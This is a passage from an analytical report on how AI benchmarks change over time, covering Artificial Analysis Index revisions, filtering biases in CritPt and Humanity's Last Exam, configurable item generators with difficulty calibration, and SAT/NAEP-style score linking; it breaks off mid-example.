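| 4.0, January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | none | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |
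| 4.1, June | IFBench | none | Terminal-Bench, τ-Bench, GDPval-AA | 34 / 24 / 24 / 18 |
| 4.2, early September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | AA-LCR | 30 / 20 / 20 / 30 |
| 4.3, September | τ³-Banking | AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench | 30 / 20 / 20 / 30 |
| 5.0, late October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, AA-Omniscience | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |

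Many of the dropped tests have short questions with definite answers. MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects, GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science, and IFBench checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Many of the additions are closer to paid work. In AA-Briefcase a model works through business projects that span several weeks, in AutomationBench-AA it operates office software, and in FrontierCode 2.0 it must make changes to open-source programs that their maintainers would accept. By October, all ten tests in January's version 4.0 had been dropped or changed.

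Artificial Analysis said it dropped IFBench and GPQA Diamond because they were saturated. In September, the company explained that it had held back updates to keep the Index stable while developers were launching major models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Even a maintainer that accepts breaks has a reason to time them carefully, because if the test changes in the week of a launch, readers can't easily tell whether a new leader owes its position to the model or to the test. But the leading models were improving so fast that the company released part of version 5 early, as versions 4.2 and 4.3.

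### A falling top score in a year of progress

The breaks make the published record misleading to anyone who reads it as a trend. On Substack, datamager complained that the Index's top score had fallen from 69 in August 2025 to 61, even though the best models had advanced from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

Artificial Analysis's own announcements roughly support the second figure. Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 60 in June 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 63 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The figure of 69 has weaker support because datamager worked from Internet Archive copies of old leaderboards that Artificial Analysis no longer displays.

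A larger and better-documented fall came with version 4.0. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the top score had dropped from 73 to 50, as Artificial Analysis intended. In September, the score of a single model, Opus 5, fell from 63 on version 4.1.1 to 51 on version 4.3. These declines reflect harder tests and different weights, so the fall from 69 to 61 is not evidence that models got worse.

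Datamager calls the breaks a "necessary evil" but argues that the same test results could support a continuous scale. Artificial Analysis seems to accept that users need a continuous measure as well, since it launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time.

### Why the open-weights gap quadrupled

In its announcement of version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was 12 points behind the overall leader, compared with 3 points on version 4.3. Someone who saw only these two figures might conclude that open-weights developers had fallen far behind within weeks.

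The new and revised tests account for most of the 12 points. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Index with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weights model with 46. Multiplying the difference between them on a test by its weight gives that test's contribution to the gap:

- Terminal-Bench-Science, on research tasks: 59% against 34%, with a weight of 15%, contributes 3.75 points.
- FrontierCode 2.0: 46% against at most 28%, with a weight of 15%, contributes at least 2.7 points.
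- HLE-Diamond, the revised Humanity's Last Exam: 68% against 37%, with a weight of 10%, contributes 3.1 points.
- The revised CritPt: 61% against 45%, with a weight of 10%, contributes 1.6 points.

Together these four tests contribute about 11 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which carried over from version 4.3. However, this calculation does not measure how much the change of tests added, because the earlier versions of Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt may also have favoured the leader.

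Version 5 also widens score differences in general. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings were 20 points apart on version 4.3 and 29 apart on version 5. GPT-6.1 Sol's spread doubled from 10 points to 20. Widening by the same factors would turn a 3-point gap into one of 4 to 6 points, which explains only part of the increase.

Tests with private questions or answers rose from 45% to 60% of the weight. That shift would widen the gap if open-weights developers had tuned their models more closely to public tests. But the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public, so the added weight on private tests is unlikely to be the main cause.

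New models may have contributed too. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead when version 4.3 appeared, while Opus 5.5 led version 5. The result also depends on whether Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as an open-weights model, since its developer had not yet released the parameters. The best models already available to download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

### How filtering magnified the gaps on CritPt

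CritPt is a set of 70 research-level physics problems. Its creators corrected errors and unclear wording in a second version, and Artificial Analysis now lets models run code while solving them. Seven leading models solved 30 of the 70 in all five attempts. The company removed those 30 from the score that counts towards the Index, leaving a "hard subset" of 40.

Suppose two of the seven models solve 54 and 50 of the 70 problems. On the full test they score 77.1% and 71.4%, a gap of 5.7 points. Both have solved all 30 of the removed problems, so they have 24 and 20 right out of the remaining 40. Their scores become 60% and 50%, and the gap grows to 10 points. For any model that solves all 30, the two scores have an exact relation:

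hard-subset score = 1.75 × full score − 0.75

Within this group, filtering resembles re-referencing in that it changes the numbers but not the evidence about which of the two models is better. That evidence comes from the problems that one model solves and the other doesn't, and none of the 30 removed problems is of that kind. Removing them multiplies both the gap and its standard error by 1.75.

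The larger gap still affects a composite index. CritPt kept its weight of 10%, so the four-problem gap now moves the Index by 1 point instead of 0.57. Artificial Analysis could have produced the same difference between these two models by keeping all 70 problems and raising the test's weight to 17.5%. The argument for filtering is that it gives all of CritPt's weight to the problems that still separate the leaders.

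Scoring only the harder problems gives less information about weaker models. If one model solves 20 of the 30 easier problems and 2 of the 40 harder ones, and another solves 10 and 2, they score 31% and 17% on the full test but tie at 5% on the hard subset. Artificial Analysis still runs all 70 problems and reports the full result separately, so users can see the difference, but the Index no longer includes it.

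Filtering can also change how a model outside the seven compares with one inside. Suppose a model in the group solves all 30 easier problems and 20 of the 40 harder ones, while an outsider solves 27 of the easier problems and 23 of the harder ones. They tie on the full test with 50 each. On the hard subset, the outsider leads by 57.5% to 50%, because the filter removed the easier problems, including the three that only the outsider failed.

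Despite its name, the hard subset produces much higher scores than the original CritPt. GPT-6 Astra leads the hard subset with 72%. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the leader on the original test with 35.7%, up from a best score of 11.5% in January 2026. The corrected problems, the coding tool and the choice of models could all contribute to the difference between the two tests. The original test was far from its ceiling when the company replaced it. Saturation became a concern for the revised test, on which models could run code.

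### Humanity's Last Exam and the bias against the models that filtered it

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that models were scoring over 90% on popular academic tests. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was meant to be harder, so before releasing it, its creators tried candidate questions on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's first o1 models, and rejected those the models could answer.

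Keeping only the questions that certain models get wrong makes the test unfair to those models. Suppose models A and B are equally capable and each knows the answers to half of a pool of 1,000 questions. If a maintainer keeps the 500 that A gets wrong, A scores 0%. B scores 50% if its knowledge is unrelated to A's, and 20% if it shares 80% of A's failures. The bias disappears only when the two models fail exactly the same questions. It may also extend to A's successors, if they have the same gaps in knowledge. Artificial Analysis therefore advises against comparing the models used for filtering directly with others on HLE.

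Chance also distorts scores in the other direction. A model sometimes fails questions it can usually answer, and the filter keeps them. When the model tries again, it gets some of them right, so its score rises a little without any improvement in ability.

Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answer keys, and models solve 90% of the other 970. The models appear to fail nearly all of the 30, so the filter keeps them along with 97 sound questions. The share of faulty questions rises from 3% of the submissions to about 24% of the test. HLE contained many errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports the findings of FutureHouse, a research organisation that checked the answers in those subjects against published literature. The filter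 was probably not the only cause, because reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. The creators ran a public bounty programme for reporting mistakes until March 2025, and a revision in May left 2,500 questions.

The original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reported a best score of 8% on the full set. By May 2026, the best models scored between 25% and 45%, according to Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The rise is too large for the filter to explain, but its exact size means little because the filter had disadvantaged the early models, the questions changed in between, and Fable 5.2 used tools.

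The creators have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions divided equally between reasoning and knowledge. Without tools, Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but Opus 5.5 scored 58% on the knowledge questions and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%, so the gap between them depends on the mix of questions. Artificial Analysis warns that these scores are not comparable with its earlier HLE results. It had used only the 2,158 text questions, and 272 of the HLE-Diamond questions include an image.

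### Running both versions for a time

Defenders of replacement can answer that a break does little harm if the maintainer runs both versions on the same models for a while. Readers can then see how much of a change in scores comes from the test. Artificial Analysis does this for some tests, and still runs GPQA Diamond, IFBench, τ³-Banking and the original CritPt on new models.

Sometimes an overlap shows that a revision hardly changes scores. The company removed, added and corrected questions in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and the median model's score fell by 0.6 points. In August it replaced the models that grade three of its tests, and most Index scores moved by less than a point, although one rose by 2.7.

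The change from version 4.0 to 4.1 mattered more. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) records the scores from 7 June, nine days before the update, and the company's announcement gives new scores for six of the same models.

| Model | 7 June, version 4.0 | 16 June, version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 |
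| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |

Opus 4.8's lead over MiniMax M3, an open-weights model, grew from 6.7 points to 12 in nine days. New models cannot explain the increase, since both figures compare the same two models. The increase suggests that changing the tests can add several points to the open-weights gap, and makes a similar effect in version 5 more plausible.

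The six models scored on both versions do not provide a reliable conversion between the two. Subtracting a constant fails because the drop in score ranged from 5 to 12 points. A straight line fitted to their scores has a slope of about 1.5, but it puts DeepSeek V4 Pro more than 3 points too low and Gemini nearly 3 points too high. Artificial Analysis estimates the random error in an Index score at less than one point either way, so most of this misfit probably comes from differences in what the two versions measure. Some could come from the models' effort settings, which MEO Advisors' list does not specify.

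An overlap is also informative only if the models tested on both versions score well away from the floor and ceiling on each, so a maintainer needs to introduce the new version while the old one still separates some current models. Artificial Analysis has stopped reporting MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, so it no longer produces all the scores needed to calculate a new model's score on version 3 of its Index.

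## The case for generating synthetic items of adjustable difficulty

Replacing tests by hand makes scores hard to compare over time, partly because nobody knows how difficult the new items are relative to the old ones until models have answered both. A configurable generator, a program that produces new items with checkable answers and has settings intended to control their difficulty, could avoid this. If the settings work, a maintainer can raise the difficulty whenever models improve, and the old and new items still share one scale because the same program made both. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues recommend research on such "fully synthetic and configurable" methods so that benchmarks like theirs can keep up with new models.

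A generator would also save people weeks of writing and checking. It could produce in seconds the 130 or so new items that the AIQ Benchmark needs to separate the two newest Gemini models, and thousands more if the maintainer wanted a smaller error. If the maintainer generates a fresh set for every test, no developer can have trained on the exact questions.

The strongest argument for generators is that they can keep a test sensitive as models improve. The maintainer can raise the difficulty until a model fails half the items, the point where its answers are most informative, and report that difficulty as the model's score. This score has no ceiling as long as the difficulty can go higher.

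### How a program builds a balanced-scale item

AIQ's algebra puzzles describe balanced scales loaded with coloured shapes. In one difficult example, 3 hearts balance 1 rectangle and 1 triangle, 2 rectangles balance 2 squares and 1 heart, and 3 squares balance 1 heart and 1 triangle. The model has to decide which of five combinations balances 5 rectangles. A program could build this item in six steps:

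1. **Sample a structure.** The program picks four shapes and decides which of them go on each of three scales.
2. **Set the difficulty.** The maintainer chooses the number of scales, the number of shapes per tray and whether to allow fractions of a shape. AIQ's picture version raised the maximum number of scales from three to four and added fractions.
3. **Compute the answer.** The program gives each shape a hidden weight, such as 8 for a heart, 11 for a rectangle, 7 for a square and 13 for a triangle. The three scales then carry 24, 22 and 21 units on each side. Five rectangles weigh 55, and so do 2 hearts and 3 triangles.
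4. **Write the text.** A template turns the equations into sentences, with colours chosen at random.
5. **Build wrong options.** The program assembles four other combinations. In the published item they weigh between 27 and 48 units.
6. **Check the answer.** The program confirms that exactly one option balances.

A solver can never work out the actual weights from the scales, because doubling all of them would leave every scale balanced. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe the puzzles as "underdetermined", meaning they have more unknowns than equations, and argue that this forces a model to deduce the answer instead of substituting values. But three equations are enough here to fix the ratios between the four weights, and routine algebra solves the item. Adding the first scale to three copies of the second and two of the third, then cancelling what appears on both sides, leaves 5 rectangles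 = 2 hearts + 3 triangles.

When there are too few scales to fix the ratios between the weights, an option might balance for the program's hidden weights but not for other weights that fit the same description. In the last step, the program therefore has to check that the option follows from the scales' equations, by testing whether the option's equation is a weighted sum of them.

One of the published easy items would fail even the simpler check. It states that 3 yellow triangles balance 3 purple crosses and asks what balances 1 yellow triangle. The answer key gives 1 purple cross, but another option is 1 yellow triangle, which balances just as well. A model that picks it would be wrongly marked incorrect. A faulty generator can repeat such a mistake in thousands of items, but its maintainer can correct them all with one change to the program.

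### Number sequences, and a clue in the wrong options

AIQ's four memory subtests use a simpler method with a single difficulty setting, the length of the sequence, which ranges from 2 to 1,600 elements. The model has to recognise a string of digits, reverse it, put it in ascending order, or sort a mixed string of digits and letters. AIQ creates the wrong options by swapping, dropping or replacing a few elements of the right answer.

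That method of making wrong options can reveal the answer. In one easy item the string is 6, 3, 5, 8, 7, 9, and each of the three wrong options swaps a different pair of digits. Taking the most common digit at each position across the four options therefore gives the right answer, and a model could do this without reading the original string. Nothing in AIQ's results shows that models do this, but using a longer string wouldn't prevent it, because the wrong options still differ from the right one in only a few places. A maintainer could remove the clue by making some wrong options from other wrong options, so that they share errors.

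### From changed numbers to libraries of generators

The simplest generators change surface details of existing questions. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school maths problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, scored about 95% either way. Changing the numbers can reveal that a model has memorised answers, but it doesn't make a test sensitive again when the best models have learned the method. Restoring sensitivity required changing the problems themselves. Adding steps made them harder, and adding one irrelevant sentence cut accuracy by up to 65%.

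*DyVal* (2023) builds each problem from a graph. In its arithmetic task, the graph's starting points hold numbers, every other point holds an operation such as addition, and the final point gives the answer. A maintainer can make the graph deeper, which lengthens the chain of steps, or wider, which gives each step more numbers to combine. The models of the time, including GPT-4, did worse as the graphs grew.

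*NPHardEval* (2023) took its difficulty levels from computer science. Its nine tasks fell into three complexity classes, which describe how quickly the work of solving a problem can grow with its size. Each task had ten levels with ten questions each, for a total of 900, and the maintainers planned to replace the questions every month. Accuracy generally fell in the harder classes. However, because a complexity class describes growth, it is a poor guide to the difficulty of any one small item. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities belongs to the hardest class, but with six cities there are only 60 routes to compare.

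These three projects are now mainly of historical interest. Since 2025, researchers have built large libraries of generators, often for training as well as testing. *REASONING GYM* (2025) contains more than 100 generators, covering algebra, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. It separates settings that change difficulty, such as the degree of a polynomial, from "stylistic" settings, such as variable names and number formats, which are not supposed to affect it. The GSM-Symbolic results are a reason to check that assumption, because changing only the numbers in those problems lowered scores.

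*Reasoning Core* (2026) gives each generator a single continuous difficulty setting, which controls features such as the length of a proof or plan. Some features must be whole numbers, so the program rounds them at random. If the setting calls for 3.4 variables, for example, 60% of the items get three variables and 40% get four. The maintainer can therefore raise the average difficulty in very small steps.

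*ArgGYM* (2026) generates items about arguments whose conclusions new information can overturn, across 12 tasks and 15 configurations. For each item, the program drafts a set of arguments, checks that they require the intended kind of reasoning, and uses a logic engine to work out which conclusions stand. It rejects any draft that fails these checks. The same program supplies a frozen set of items and fresh ones, so an evaluator can look for memorisation by comparing a model's scores on the two.

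*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) provides the best evidence that a generator can produce items too hard for strong models. It tested models including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks that people find easy but tedious. In every family of tasks, the models failed once the difficulty settings were high enough. Each setting had 20 random items, so a score near 50% had a standard error of 11 percentage points, which made the experiment better suited to finding these failures than to ranking the models.

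Language models can also write the items. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) specified four data structures, three kinds of inference and rules that every game had to satisfy, then had GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 write more than 2,000 candidate games. Filtering left 474. Each is a program with five difficulty levels, so the models had in effect written small generators. The filtering was based partly on how the same three models performed on the games. This can bias a test for or against the models used to filter it, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam.

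*MorphoBench* (2025) goes further by using key statements from a model's solution to make its questions harder or easier. It has over 1,300 questions and tunes their difficulty against models such as o3 and GPT-5. A question that exploits a gap in o3's reasoning may be much easier for a model without that gap, so a method that works well against one model doesn't by itself produce a common scale for comparing models.

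### Turning a setting into a measured difficulty

A higher difficulty setting makes an item more complicated, but a maintainer can't tell from the setting how much harder models will find it. *ArgGYM* describes its own configurations as "increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty". *SPARK* (2026) assigns each of 4,500 generated problems a difficulty between 0 and 1, based on features such as the number of steps or the size of a graph. Each of its three domains has its own scale, so a logic problem and a graph problem both rated 0.7 may not be equally hard.

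Educational testers face the same problem in automatic item generation, where they produce questions from templates. One of their standard tools is the linear logistic test model (LLTM), which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer described in 1973. It treats an item's difficulty b as a weighted sum of the item's features:

b = c + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_Kq_K

Each q is the value of a feature, such as the number of scales in a puzzle. Each w is the difficulty that one unit of that feature adds, and c sets the zero point. The resulting difficulty, b, goes into the item response curve with a = 1, so the log-odds of a right answer are θ − b.

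Suppose, for balanced-scale puzzles without multiple-choice options, that c is −2, each scale adds 0.9, fractions add 0.6 and presenting the puzzle as a picture adds 1.0. With a reference model at θ = 0 and a newer model at θ = 2.2, the formula gives these predictions:

| Item | Calculation | Difficulty b | Reference model's chance | Newer model's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale, in words | −2 + 0.9 | −1.1 | 75% | 96% |
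| Three scales, in words | −2 + 2.7 | 0.7 | 33% | 82% |
| Four scales and fractions, in words | −2 + 3.6 + 0.6 | 2.2 | 10% | 50% |
| Four scales and fractions, in a picture | −2 + 3.6 + 0.6 + 1.0 | 3.2 | 4% | 27% |

The third kind of item would be the most informative about the newer model. If a model with θ = 5 appeared later, evaluators could use the formula to choose puzzles written in words with seven scales and fractions, which have a predicted difficulty of 4.9. But that prediction may be wrong if the weights came from puzzles with one to four scales, because the seventh scale might add much more difficulty than the fourth, or none.

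A generator's features also never explain item difficulty completely. In AIQ's regression, item difficulties within a subtest have a standard deviation of 1.84 in log-odds. If the features explained 80% of that variance, the remaining standard deviation would be 0.82. An item aimed at a 50% success rate would typically land between 31% and 69%, compared with 14% to 86% if the features explained nothing.

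This leftover variation makes scores from different fresh sets harder to compare. Two sets of 40 items made with the same settings would differ in average difficulty by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 in the first case and 0.41 in the second. A difference of 0.41 is almost as large as the estimated gap between Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro. A maintainer can reduce this error by making the sets larger, or remove it from a comparison of two models by giving both the same fresh items.

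### Calibrating the weights on reference models

To estimate the weights, the maintainer generates items that combine the features in many ways, gives them to several reference models of different ability, and fits one regression to all the answers. Fixing one reference model's ability at zero sets the scale. Suppose 100 items include fractions, 100 similar items don't, five models each solve about half of them, and the leftover variation is 0.82. The weight for fractions would then have a standard error of about 0.17, so the maintainer could measure an effect of 0.6 fairly well with only 1,000 answers.

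Benchmark maintainers can measure the difficulty of new items instead of predicting it, because reference models can answer them within minutes. Educational testers normally have to try out new questions on people, which *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) describes as slow and expensive, so they have looked for ways to predict difficulty from a question's text. According to *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (2026), such predictions have had moderate to strong accuracy in some settings. Asking a language model to write a question at a stated level is less dependable. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation* (2026) notes that prompts naming a level of thinking often control the required reasoning inconsistently.

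The weights need recalibrating when the settings move beyond the range already tested, when models gain new tools, or when a new model's errors don't follow the predicted order of difficulty. Results on AIQ's algebra puzzles suggest that a weight can change between model generations. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 35 of 39 puzzles in words but only 27 of 39 in pictures, which makes the picture version about 1.4 harder in log-odds. Gemini 3.0 Flash solved 37 in words and 36 in pictures, a difference of about 0.4. A maintainer who kept the weight from 2.5 Pro would probably have overestimated how hard pictures were for 3.0 Flash. But 3.0 Flash made so few mistakes that the 0.4 estimate is very uncertain, and only harder puzzles in both formats could show whether the weight changed.

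A feature's weight can also vary across the feature's range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared the time people need for 228 software tasks with the difficulty of those tasks for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose roughly with the logarithm of the time. A designer would therefore add much less difficulty by moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than by moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both moves multiply the time by ten.

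### Rare words that were no harder

A setting can fail to control difficulty, as word rarity did in AIQ's Vocabulary subtest. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used a database of word frequencies to favour rare words, expecting them to be harder for models. Accuracy changed significantly along the intended order of difficulty in the other eight subtests, but the slope for Vocabulary was flat. In the LLTM, the weight for rarity would be close to zero.

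The database counts words in film and television subtitles, so it measures how often a word occurs in dialogue. A language model also learns from dictionaries, reference works and law reports. "Investiture", the published example of a difficult word, is rare in films but has a clear definition in many written sources. The answer options may also have helped the model, since the correct definition is the longest of the five in both published examples.

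Defenders of generators can reply that this was a poor choice of feature, and that the team discovered the problem just by running the test. They could look for a better feature, such as how closely the wrong definitions resemble the right one, and measure its weight before relying on it. But the slopes in the other subtests don't prove that their settings still work for the newest models. The team pooled the answers of several models, and 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on any of the four memory subtests, so their accuracy there was flat as well.

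### Longer items and the ability they measure

AIQ's maintainers could lengthen its sequences again, but models' input limits restrict how far. The longest item has 1,600 elements in the question and about as many in each of four options, or about 8,000 in all. Even Gemini 1.5 Flash could take in far more than that, up to a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Its mistakes therefore reflect imprecise handling of long sequences, and the subtests could measure progress in that skill. But if the sequences were 100 times longer, one item would contain about 800,000 elements plus the commas between them. Many models would then fail because the item didn't fit, whatever their skill at sorting or reversing.

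Making a task longer also lowers the success rate of any model that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a model completes each step of a calculation correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It completes 100 steps correctly 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The model may be as capable of the last step as the first, so a collapse in accuracy at high difficulty settings doesn't show that it lacks the method.

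This sensitivity to small error rates is also an advantage of long items. A second model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time is hard to tell apart from the first on a single step, but it finishes 100 steps 61% of the time. The first model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps and the second about 138. This difference matters for AI agents meant to work for hours without supervision. However, the example breaks an assumption of the LLTM, because each extra step lowers the less reliable model's log-odds of success by more. The gap between the two models grows from 0.7 at 10 steps to 2.1 at 400, so no single weight for length fits both.

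Maintainers can separate the effects of length and reasoning by varying them independently. They can pad a short problem with irrelevant text until it is as long as a complex one, then estimate separate weights for word count and the number of reasoning steps. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* already includes game variants with irrelevant sentences in the rules. But padding adds another demand, because the model must also ignore distractions.

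### Code, and training on the generator

A model that can run code can solve some families of generated items at any difficulty setting. It can reverse or sort 1,600 digits with one line of Python, and solve balanced-scale problems with a standard routine for linear equations. Raising the difficulty then achieves almost nothing, because the same program solves the harder items.

A 2025 dispute showed that models' scores on a puzzle can depend heavily on the form of answer requested. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave models puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs and needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. Accuracy fell to around zero by about ten discs, or 1,023 moves. Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that writing out every move tests how much text a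 model can produce. In his small trial, models did well on a 15-disc puzzle when he asked for a program that prints the moves. He also pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles on which models had scored zero had no solution, which a solvability check would have caught.

Evaluators can respond by banning code, or by reporting results with and without it on separate scales. A ban makes sense for measuring unaided reasoning, but a company would learn little from the results about a model that will have access to a computer when deployed. Evaluators can also generate tasks in which the hard part is finding out what to compute. In the interactive games, for instance, the program hides information that the model has to uncover through well-chosen questions. Code can help the model plan those questions, but it can't read the hidden state.

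Fresh items stop a developer from training on the exact test questions, but anyone with the generator can produce millions of similar ones to train on. Public libraries of generators exist partly for this purpose. *REASONING GYM* supplies tasks with automatic rewards for reinforcement learning, and *Reasoning Core* can adapt the difficulty to a model's progress during training. Comparing scores on frozen and fresh items would not reveal this kind of training, because practice on the generator raises both.

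A model that can solve any new item in a family has acquired a real skill, but people usually want a benchmark to measure something broader than skill at one kind of puzzle. A maintainer can test for broader improvement by keeping some families of generators private and checking whether scores on them rise along with scores on the public ones. If only the public scores rise, the gain is narrow. The style of the private families will also become familiar over time, so the maintainer still has to design new ones.

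### Can AI models design the evaluations?

If models could design good evaluations themselves, maintainers might no longer have to invent each new family by hand. METR tested this as part of a November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the results. The researchers considered none of them useful, but their bar was evidently lower than an evaluation METR would want to use, because they rated some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar".

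The result depends on the judgement of one organisation's researchers, who may have wanted something more original than another family of puzzles. It doesn't contradict the success of the 474 interactive games, because people had already decided what those games should measure and which rules they had to follow. Models can therefore supply many of the items while people still choose which ability to measure. The rating for Opus 5.5 suggests this division of work may not last long.

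Generators work best where a program can check the answer, as in algebra, logic and planning, and better design may not remove this limit. No program can reliably decide whether a research proposal is worth pursuing, and METR needed human experts to decide whether an evaluation was worth running.

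## The case for linking many tests on one continuous scale

Generators only cover abilities that a program can check, so maintainers will have to keep replacing other tests by hand. Scores from the new tests can still be comparable with earlier ones. Organisations that test people have changed their questions for decades and kept scores comparable from year to year, and AI evaluators have started to borrow their methods.

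### How the SAT and NAEP keep their scales

The SAT, an entrance exam for American colleges, regularly uses new questions. One version may be harder than another, so the testers adjust scores before reporting them. For decades they did this by giving candidates a short unscored section with questions from earlier versions. Suppose candidates average 60 right answers on a new 100-question version, and an earlier group averaged 64 on the old one. Both groups average 70% on the repeated questions. The groups are then about equally able and the new version is about 4 questions harder, so 60 on the new version should earn the same reported score as 64 on the old one.

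This procedure maintained a scale from 1941, when the College Board, which owns the SAT, set that year's average score at 500. Later candidates were a larger and more varied group, and their average fell well below 500. In 1995 the College Board recentred the scale on students who had finished school in 1990. The class of 1995 averaged 428 on the verbal section on the old scale and 504 on the new one. The questions stayed the same, so this was re-referencing, and the College Board published a conversion table so that old and new scores could still be compared.

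Recentring made the SAT less sensitive at the top. The maximum remained 800, and every old verbal score from 730 to 800 became 800 on the new scale, so colleges could no longer use the scores to tell those candidates apart. A maintainer who rescales an AI benchmark can avoid this by not capping the scale.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a government survey of what American pupils know, runs two tests. Its designers revise the main assessment from time to time so that it covers what schools teach now. The long-term trend assessment has tested the reading of 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds since 1971 and their maths since 1973, and its content has changed very little, so it can show whether pupils do better than their parents' generation did.

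Changing how a test is given can shift its scores, as NAEP's 1986 reading assessment showed. The average scores of 9- and 17-year-olds were sharply lower than in 1984. Many of the questions were the same, but NAEP had changed their order, their timing and the booklets in which they appeared. In 1988 its researchers gave the 1984 and 1986 booklets to comparable groups of pupils and traced much of the fall to these changes. AI evaluators who run an old benchmark with a new prompt, tool or time limit risk mistaking the effect of that change for a change in the model's ability.

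AI benchmark designers can't simply copy the trend assessment, because models would saturate an unchanging test within a few years. They need a series of tests, each linked to the next.

### Equating, linking and what connects two tests

Equating, which the SAT's testers use, makes scores on different versions of the same test interchangeable. The versions have to cover the same content with similar difficulty and precision. Linking is the broader term for putting scores from any two tests on one scale. A coding test and a physics test aren't versions of one test, so AI evaluators can link them but not equate them. Two models with the same linked score may still have different strengths.

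Linking two tests requires some overlap between them. In a common-item design, two groups take different tests that share some questions, as in the SAT example. In a common-person design, the same people take both tests.

The common-person design suits AI very well because a model with fixed parameters, unlike a person, doesn't get tired or learn from the first test before taking the second. An evaluator can therefore run it on fifty benchmarks in any order. Linking tests through shared items is riskier. If newer models have trained on those items, the link will make the new test look harder than it is.

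The simplest link between two ability scales is a straight line:

new score = A × old score + B

A score on the new scale equals A times the old score plus B. A converts the unit and B adjusts the starting point, as 1.8 and 32 do in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Suppose one model scores 1.0 on the old scale and 0.5 on the new one, and another scores 2.0 on both. The old scores differ by 1.0 and the new ones by 1.5, so A is 1.5 and B is −1.0. A model with 3.0 on the old scale should then score 3.5 on the new one. Calculating A and B takes at least two models, but with only two, the evaluator can't check the result. With six or ten, the evaluator can see how far each model lies from the fitted line.

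### One equation for 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks at once. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assumed that every score follows one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the two-parameter item response curve, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single item. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α measures how quickly scores rise with capability. The slope is steeper when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard than when it mixes easy and hard ones, because a model that can solve one of several equally hard tasks needs only a little more capability to solve most of them.

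Ho and colleagues used benchmark averages because many benchmarks have no public results for individual items. The drawback is that a benchmark's influence on the results no longer depends on how many items it has, so splitting one into two similar halves would double the influence of its questions.

The equation makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model A has taken only an easy benchmark and scored 60%, while model B has taken only a hard one and scored 50%. A third model, M, scored 90% on the easy benchmark and 30% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the log-odds of a score equal C − D, which gives the comparison in three steps:

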